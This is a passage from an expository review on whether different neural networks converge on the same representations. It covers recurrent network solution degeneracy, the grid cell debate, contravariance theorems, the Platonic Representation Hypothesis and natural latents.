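The topology was not completely universal either. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out fewer than a tenth of the networks because they had an unusual number of fixed points. The arrangement of fixed points also varied somewhat with the activation function in a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other.

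The flip-flop task forces a network to distinguish eight situations, since each requires a different output. The network could do this with eight fixed points, but it could also, for instance, keep its activity moving in eight different patterns that each produce a steady output.

### Several ways to remember a number

Even networks with only two neurons can solve the same task in different ways. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 such networks to start in the state (1, 0) and reach (0, 1) at time 10. Some settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it and faded to zero. All of these are solutions because the task sets a target only for time 10.

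They then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks. In *delayed discrimination*, a network receives two pulses separated by a variable delay and must indicate which was bigger. Some networks stored the first pulse by staying close to a fixed point. Others used a repeating cycle of activity, even though the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle.

In another task, the network received two pulses and had to wait as long as the interval between them before producing its own. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of internal states, and others used separate sequences. For each task, the 400 networks fell into a handful of types, and networks trained with identical settings could belong to different types. The types often behaved differently outside the range they were trained on. For example, with longer delays and larger pulses, the output of a network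 that used cycles began to oscillate.

Turner and colleagues describe their results as "superficially opposite" to the 2019 ones, and suggest that the choice of tasks and the unfamiliar inputs explain the difference. The tasks probably matter a good deal. A flip-flop has to hold its output steady until a pulse arrives at an unpredictable time, which suits fixed points, whereas a network can't measure time unless something in it changes.

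They also point out that a more complex task could leave fewer solutions, because it imposes more constraints, or more solutions, because it may allow more algorithms. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, studied 20 networks that had to switch between four rhythms. In every network, a largely separate group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm, but how the network switched between a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run.

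### Three kinds of similarity

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the contravariance principle directly in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Solution degeneracy* is the extent to which networks that do a task equally well differ from one another. The researchers trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from a series of movements. Each condition had 50 networks, trained to about the same error.

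They measured degeneracy in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delay and calculated how much error varied across the networks. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's activity changed over time and compared the rules, ignoring rotations. For weights, they compared the connections between units after renumbering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

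Adding more inputs and outputs made the tasks harder. In delayed discrimination, so did lengthening the delay or requiring the network to report how much the two pulses differed. The table shows the effects of difficulty and three other factors.

| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| How much training reshaped the network's initial features | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
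| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties favouring sparse or simple connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The principle held for dynamics and behaviour but not for weights. One likely reason is that harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting values, so networks with different starting weights ended up further apart.

The dynamics didn't converge on a single solution, though. Differences between networks were on average about ten times as large as differences between two samples of activity from the same network. When Huang and colleagues measured how well a linear map could align the networks' activity, harder tasks did not consistently improve the match. As in the 2019 study, the result depended on whether geometry or dynamics was compared.

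Larger networks were more alike than smaller ones, at least when the researchers held the amount of feature learning constant. Yet a larger network has at least as many possible solutions, because it can do anything a smaller one can by leaving its extra units unused. All such experiments therefore measure only which solutions training tends to find, and those can become more alike even as the number of possible solutions grows.

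### Solutions that ordinary training misses

A researcher can look for other solutions by rewarding a network for differing from earlier ones. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained 40 ordinary networks to add up one of two noisy signals, as in the 2019 study. All 40 found the same kind of solution. For each signal, the network moved along a line of near-fixed points as the total changed.

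They then trained another network on the same task, with a penalty if its activity could linearly predict the first network's activity. The penalty ignored the activity that directly produced the output, since this has to be similar in any two successful networks. The new network kept its total in oscillating activity. In the ordinary networks, activity for the two versions of the task occupied different regions of activity space, but in the new one it differed mainly in the shape of its path. Some of the information would therefore be harder to find with a linear probe.

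The same method produced networks that solved the three-bit flip-flop task without using fixed points to store the bits. Fixed points are therefore contingent for this task, no matter how often ordinary training produces them. The networks without fixed points sometimes did better than ordinarily trained ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, examine why training prefers some solutions. A linear network of N units receives a pulse and has to output its size after a delay τ. What it outputs at other times doesn't matter. If W holds the weights between units, b the input weights and c the output weights, the network succeeds when

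cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a single equation in N² + 2N unknowns, or 10,200 for a network of 100 units, so a great many networks satisfy it.

Different penalties favour different solutions. If large weights are penalized, the best network keeps the number in one slowly fading pattern of activity for the whole delay. If activity is penalized, a network does better to pass a faint signal through a chain of patterns and amplify it just before the output. With the size of the output weights fixed, the total activity can't fall below τ/N for a pulse of typical size 1, so a longer chain can use less activity. But amplifying the signal also amplifies noise, so a network that has to resist noise can't reduce its activity as much.

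Ordinary training favours small weights, which helps explain why independently trained networks often look alike. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) describe the result of such training as "a single point in a vast space of task-compatible solutions" in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*. Brains are subject to other constraints, such as the energy that activity uses, so they may have arrived at different solutions.

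### The dispute over grid cells

A *grid cell* is a neuron that fires whenever an animal crosses any of the points in a triangular lattice. Mammals have grid cells in a brain area called the entorhinal cortex. Many researchers think they help with *path integration*, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements.

In 2018, *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* and a paper by Andrea Banino and colleagues reported that networks trained on spatial tasks developed grid-like units. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later proposed a theory of why this happens. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction* (2023) uses the name *path integration hypothesis* for the claim that networks generally develop grid-like units when they learn to path integrate. If that were true, grid cells would be an impressive example of a task producing the same structure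 in brains and machines.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training networks with many different settings. The networks almost always learned to path integrate but almost never developed grid-like units. The exceptions depended on the *readout*, the output that researchers train the network to produce. The readout can be coordinates or the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds to a particular location, and researchers choose how those cells respond. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete says that relaxing any of several requirements on the readout usually eliminates the grid cells, although the networks still do the task.

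Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their theory specifies conditions, including some on the readout, under which a grid should form. On this view, a network without grid cells is not evidence against the theory if it breaks those conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues responded with further papers, including one on the theory's assumptions. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, cites both sides.

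Both sides could be right. Some recurrent networks path integrate without grid cells, so the task does not force grid cells on every such network. But path integration combined with a certain readout may still reliably produce them. The dispute would then be about whether the brain has anything like that readout. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that it does, and say that the networks' grid-like units lack key properties of real grid cells.

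Other experiments also suggest that grid cells can arise without path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a network that navigated by sight and had no memory, so it couldn't have been adding up its movements. The lattice was hexagonal when the researchers trained the network in small steps, and tended to be square when they used larger ones.

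In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), networks developed units with repeating firing patterns whatever the random seed. But one change to the model cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them while leaving place cells intact. Repeating the experiment with new seeds, as researchers often do, would not have shown that the grid cells depend on the model's design.

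### From a linear match to matching units

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems, mainly about layered networks without recurrence. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). The theorems also cover a smooth version of this function, without the bend at z = 0.

Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one network's sums into the other's without losing information. They are *strongly aligned* if the individual units match, apart from their scale. Weak alignment at one layer doesn't imply strong alignment. For example, one network might have two units with sums x and y, while another has two units with sums x + y and x − y. Either pair can be computed from the other, but no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

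The next layer's sums bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0 in the first network, and along x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 in the second. A linear map can stretch or combine sums but can't move their bends, so the networks can't also be weakly aligned at this layer. Two networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore have their bends in the same places, so the units that produce those bends match.

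This argument applies only to units that make a difference. Yamins and Nayebi say that a unit, or *axis*, is *used* if its sum crosses zero on the task's inputs and the next layer reads its output. They measure the difficulty of a task at a given layer by m(ε), the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can bring its error down to ε. If the layer has d units and the first network achieves that error, then

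share of units that match ≥ m(ε) / d.

In a layer of 100 units, at least 60 per cent of the units are guaranteed to have a partner in the other network if the task requires at least 60 units, but only 5 per cent are if it requires just five.

A second set of theorems needs weak alignment only at the last layer compared. It assumes that the networks are *minimal*, meaning roughly that every unit makes its own distinguishable contribution. The bends in a layer's sums then show which units in the previous layer produced them. If two networks have matching sums at one layer, their units at the previous layer must match, and the argument repeats back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*.

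The name comes from an experiment on image networks trained from different seeds. A linear map could match two networks quite closely before each layer's nonlinear step, but less closely after it. The match was close again at the next layer.

### How much the assumptions carry

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is "probably inevitable" for hard enough tasks. The theorems support this only with several further assumptions. First, zippering assumes that the networks' last layers already match linearly, which is a stronger condition than doing the task equally well. For example, two networks can add modulo 113 by the clock method and get every sum right while sharing no frequencies. No linear map can then turn one network's scores for the possible answers into the other's, so the theorem doesn't apply to their earlier layers.

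If two language models meet the diversity condition and give identical next-token probabilities, their last layers match up to a linear transformation, but they may not if the probabilities are only close.

The new theorems also depend heavily on minimality, as did Wentworth's theorem about what a regulator must store. Nayebi had already shown that agents with minimal memories must draw the same distinctions, and the new theorems add that, in these networks, the match is linear. Without minimality, a network can contain extra units that compute something irrelevant or repeat what others do. Trained networks often keep information they don't need, as the sentence encoders did with verb tense. A network can also be economical in different ways. Among Qian and Pehlevan's alternative solutions, the network with the smallest weights is very different from the one with the least activity.

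The difficulty m(ε) is hard to measure because it depends on the best possible network, which may be unknown. Yamins and Nayebi argue that difficult tasks probably use a fair share of each layer, because language models keep improving as they get larger. This is some evidence that the extra units are useful, but it doesn't show that the task requires them, because a narrower network might do as well and training may have failed to find it. They suggest narrowing layers or removing units to estimate how many units a task requires.

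There are also exceptional networks for which zippering fails. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing one, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Networks that learn modular addition, for example, develop regular waves. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

Real networks never match perfectly, and small errors can grow on the way back through the layers. The theorem for approximate matches guarantees that the share of units in layer r that match with accuracy θ is at least

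1 − e² ∏L² / ((1 − θ)² d),

where e is the error at the last layer compared and each L limits how much the error can grow from one layer to the one before. Suppose that e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, every layer has 100 units and every L is 2. The guarantee is 96 per cent one layer back, 84 per cent two layers back and 36 per cent three layers back. Four layers back, it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate L for real networks, so it isn't clear how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

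They cite the study by Huang and colleagues as support, because harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike while their weights diverged. But weak alignment is a linear match between representations, and the study's closest measure of this didn't improve consistently as tasks got harder. This doesn't refute the theorems, which haven't been proved for such recurrent networks. The networks also had 128 units for tasks as simple as remembering a few bits, so they were probably far from minimal.

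## Large models: whether different systems arrive at the same concepts

In each of these studies, the recurrent networks learned the same small task from the same kind of data. Large models differ more from one another. They may have different architectures and objectives, and one may have learned from text and another from photographs. Some researchers nevertheless expect capable models to arrive at much the same concepts. One possible reason is that few representations suit the many tasks these models perform. Another is that the world has a structure that any good model of it must capture.

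### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, which correspond to images and text in the hypothesis.

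An *embedding* is the list of numbers a model computes for an input. Two models may use their numbers in unrelated ways, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model places close together. For each item i in a dataset, they found the sets N₁(i) and N₂(i) of its k nearest neighbours in the two models. The alignment score is the average over all items of

|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k,

the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used images from Wikipedia with their captions. Suppose a vision model picks the ten images most like a photograph of a lighthouse, and a language model picks the ten captions most like the lighthouse's caption. If three of the ten match, the score for that item is 0.3.

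Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. With ten nearest neighbours per item, that means the two models shared fewer than two on average. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on a dataset of a thousand items, so 0.16 is still far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference between the models.

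"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had embeddings more similar to one another.

Other results suggest that alignment depends on the training objective and the dataset. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, were more closely aligned with language models than other vision models were, but this alignment fell after further training to classify images. Longer, more detailed captions also raised alignment scores for the same models and images.

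### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. This is the contravariance principle, which Yamins and Nayebi turned into theorems for minimal networks. It has the same weakness here, since a smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones.

They also argue that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, since they can express more functions. This helps models converge only if there is a single best representation. When several are equally good, as in a task with ties, two large models can settle on different ones.

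Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. But it doesn't determine which of several equally simple solutions a network finds. Two networks that add modulo 113 with different frequencies can have the same weights in different places, so neither is simpler.

### A world in which two kinds of data give the same answer

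Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A *contrastive* learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. If it learns this perfectly, under mild conditions its embeddings f satisfy

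f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. If a and b each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5, because they occur together five times as often as they would by chance.

Replacing every picture with its description doesn't change these probabilities. A learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions therefore end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant. If the constants also match, their embeddings can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

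Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so exactly. Huh and colleagues point out that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to picture. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information, which may be why detailed captions raised the scores. As a test on real data, they worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared this with what language models had learned from text. The two arrangements of colours were roughly the same and resembled human perception.

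### Neighbours and distances

Whether models appear to be converging depends on how researchers measure similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have not become more alike. One cause is that researchers compare many pairs of layers and combine the results, for instance by reporting the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 noisy scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

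To correct for this, they calibrated each score against the scores obtained by randomly shuffling which items correspond. After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of embeddings no longer rose much with model size, while measures based on nearest neighbours still did. As models grew, they agreed more on which items were close together, but not much more on the distances between them.

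Suppose a model places six items in three tight pairs along a line: cat and dog, then car and truck, then oak and pine. A second model has the same pairs but puts the trees in the middle. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the animals are closer to the vehicles in the first and to the trees in the second. Gröger and colleagues call their narrower claim, that models converge on local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

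*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correction leaves open whether the whole arrangement converges. It shows that calibrating the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in a whole-arrangement measure. The paper also orders the criteria for alignment in a lattice, with some stricter than others. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement on the strictest criterion, but most of the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, which is near the bottom. In thousands of training runs, the paper found that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet, so at least some of the agreement is contingent on training.

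*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what models are converging on. It argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment, because an embedding depends on both the model and the data.

A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), warns that some measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for evidence of how a representation functions within the whole system. Getting that evidence takes interventions rather than probes, because two models could place the same items close together but use that similarity differently.

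### Connecting one model to another

*Model stitching* is a better test of whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, then check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi that combined a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise places. The combination performed well, so the later layers of one could use what the early layers of the other produced. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Other researchers found that a single linear map could connect a vision model to a language model well enough for the combined system to answer questions about pictures.

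But a trained connection learns from examples, so it may do some of the translation itself. Huh and colleagues suggested that if embeddings converge, it should be possible to map one model's embeddings to another's without paired examples. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues published a method for doing this with text embeddings. Without pairs, the method has to rely on the overall shape of each collection of embeddings, so its success is evidence that the shapes match. But text models learn from human writing, often much the same writing, so the match could come from the training data rather than the world.

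### Two agents that pass the same tests

Nayebi gives conditions under which two agents must have the same memories except for the labels. As in the earlier memory theorem, each agent bets on whether tests will succeed. A history's *decision profile* lists the right bet on each test: "success" if the probability of success is at least ½ + γ, and "failure" if it is at most ½ − γ. If the probability is closer to ½ than the margin γ, the entry is blank.

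Corollary 5 assumes that both agents' average regret goes to zero on the same tests. It also assumes that their memories are minimal, so histories with the same profile always produce the same memory, and that whenever two profiles differ, some test in use calls for opposite, confident bets. The argument then has three steps:

1. By the memory theorem, an agent whose regret goes to zero can't have the same memory after two histories with different profiles.
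2. By minimality, the same profile always gives the same memory. Each agent therefore has exactly one memory state for each profile.
3. To translate from one agent to the other, find the profile that goes with the first agent's memory, then find the second agent's memory for that profile.

For example, suppose the cue for up or down in the T-maze appears in a red or blue frame, whose colour is irrelevant to which way to turn. The table shows what four agents remember at the junction. All four always choose the correct turn.

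| Cue and frame | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, red | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Up, blue | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Down, red | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Down, blue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A and B are minimal, and replacing 0 with 5 and 1 with 2 turns A's memory into B's. C also remembers the colour of the frame after an "up" cue, and D remembers it after a "down" cue. If C is in state 3, D could be in state 2 or 3, and if D is in state 1, C could be in state 1 or 2, so neither memory determines the other, even though C and D have the same number of states and make the same choices. The four agents need to share only the distinction between the cues.

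The corollary's conditions are stricter than they seem. Suppose γ is 0.2, and a test succeeds 55 per cent of the time after one history and 45 per cent after another. If this is the only test, both profiles are blank, so a minimal agent has to give the two histories the same memory. Its average regret over the two is then at least 0.09, so the regret can't go to zero. The corollary therefore applies only when tests like this don't require different bets. It also covers only pairs of histories that end with the same observation, because those are the only ones the evaluation compares.

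### Natural latents

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but not that either agent has a task.

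A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). If you know Λ, observing one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out Λ from either part alone.

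Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a latent that mediates. The theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

A short proof shows that a natural latent is enough. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

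For the converse, Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂. He could equally use all of X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 100. You can almost always tell the kind of coin from either batch, because the chance that most flips in a batch land on the coin's less likely side is less than one in 10²². Once you know the kind of coin, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. The kind of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

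Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the kind of coin and Bob remembers every flip in the first batch. Bob's memory is much larger, but it still determines Alice's concept. Anyone who can predict the second batch perfectly from a stored summary of the first has a latent that mediates between the two batches. So if a natural latent exists, the summary must determine it. As with causal states, this applies to both the smallest possible memory and a complete record.

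Wentworth and Lorell's own example is harder. A coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 is flipped 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The exact bias mediates between the two batches, but it isn't redundant, because no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Whether the first batch had more heads than tails is nearly redundant. The second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly from coins that are close to fair.

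The theorem allows for such errors. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂ bits for each part, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Knowing the bias of the coin therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

But the majority doesn't mediate between the batches. Each batch carries about 3.9 bits of information about the other, and the majority accounts for less than one bit of that. A batch with 900 heads predicts a very different second batch than a batch with 510 does. An agent could explain more of the connection by using the bias rounded to the nearest tenth or hundredth, but the finer the rounding, the more often the two batches will give different values. This case therefore has only approximate natural latents.

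The exact bias comes closer to meeting a weaker, *stochastic* condition, which requires that once you have seen one batch, the other adds nothing about the latent. Here a second batch adds about half a bit. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent meets the weaker condition, some other latent nearly meets the original one. The proof had an error, but in August 2026 Lorell completed a computer-checked proof with the help of AI models. The new latent's total error is at most a constant times the old one's. Further computer-checked proofs reduced the constant from 1,771 to 96.

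This is still too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total error of about 1 bit, so the guarantee is 96 bits, but a latent containing no information would have an error of only 3.9 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true constant is close to 2.

### Structure in the tests and structure in the world

Nayebi's corollary and the theorem about natural latents both identify something that two agents must share, and both allow an agent to know more. They differ in what determines the shared part. In the maze, C and D share the cue because of the tests the evaluator chose. If the tests also covered the colour of the frame, the agents would have to remember that too. Alice and Bob share the kind of coin because each batch of flips contains the same information about the coin, which is a fact about the world rather than a choice of tests.

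However, someone also has to choose the two parts of the world. Temperature is nearly a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium, because you can estimate it accurately from either region and it explains almost everything they have in common. If the two parts are instead single molecules, you can't work out the temperature from the speed of either one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide up their observations. An agent that only dealt with single molecules might have no use for the concept of temperature.

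Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias are related, because heads on the first makes heads on the second more likely. But the two flips can differ, so no quantity that varies can be worked out with certainty from each flip alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity is always the same in both observations and accounts for the whole connection between them.

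The assumption that both agents make the same predictions also matters. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the first agent has a natural latent that contains the whole message, while the second has an empty one.

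These agents arguably disagree about something important, even if the divergence looks small compared with a million bits. The post also describes another way of constructing natural latents that reduces the problem. The agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the message. A guarantee of this kind holds in general, though it weakens as the number of variables grows.

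The theorem doesn't determine how a trained network would store a natural latent, which may be scrambled or mixed with other information. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity for passing on information to represent natural latents separately, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the two parts. This is plausible but requires a further assumption about training, much as Nayebi's corollary requires minimality. A transformer that can attend to the first batch of flips may not need to summarise it.

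### The world or the training data?

Large models mostly learn from text, code and photographs that people produced, and their designers use similar architectures and training methods. Agreement between models could come from the world, from human habits of describing it, or from the way the models learn. Comparing images with captions doesn't separate these explanations, because people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions using human concepts. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

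Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing models trained on different kinds of data about the same world. For instance, they could compare a language model with a network trained on sonar or radar recordings without human labels. If the world forces a concept such as "solid object", the sonar or radar network should learn it too, provided the recordings contain enough information. If the concept appears only in models that learn from human descriptions, those descriptions are the more likely cause.

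Researchers can also keep the data the same and change the training method, as in the comparison of the two skull networks. If language models trained in very different ways predicted text equally well but differed in which items they represented as similar, the agreement among current models would be contingent on the training method.

A simulated world allows a more direct test, because researchers can decide which natural latents it contains. In one version, all the objects in a room could share a temperature, and in another, each could have its own. The researchers could predict which concept the networks should share, then train the same kinds of network on the same amount of data from each version. Suppose networks shared a concept of room temperature only in the first version, and changing that concept inside a network changed its predictions for every object in the room. The best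 explanation for the shared concept would then be the structure of that world.

Even then, ordinary training might have missed networks that predict equally well without the concept, so researchers would also need to search for them, as Qian and Pehlevan did with recurrent networks.
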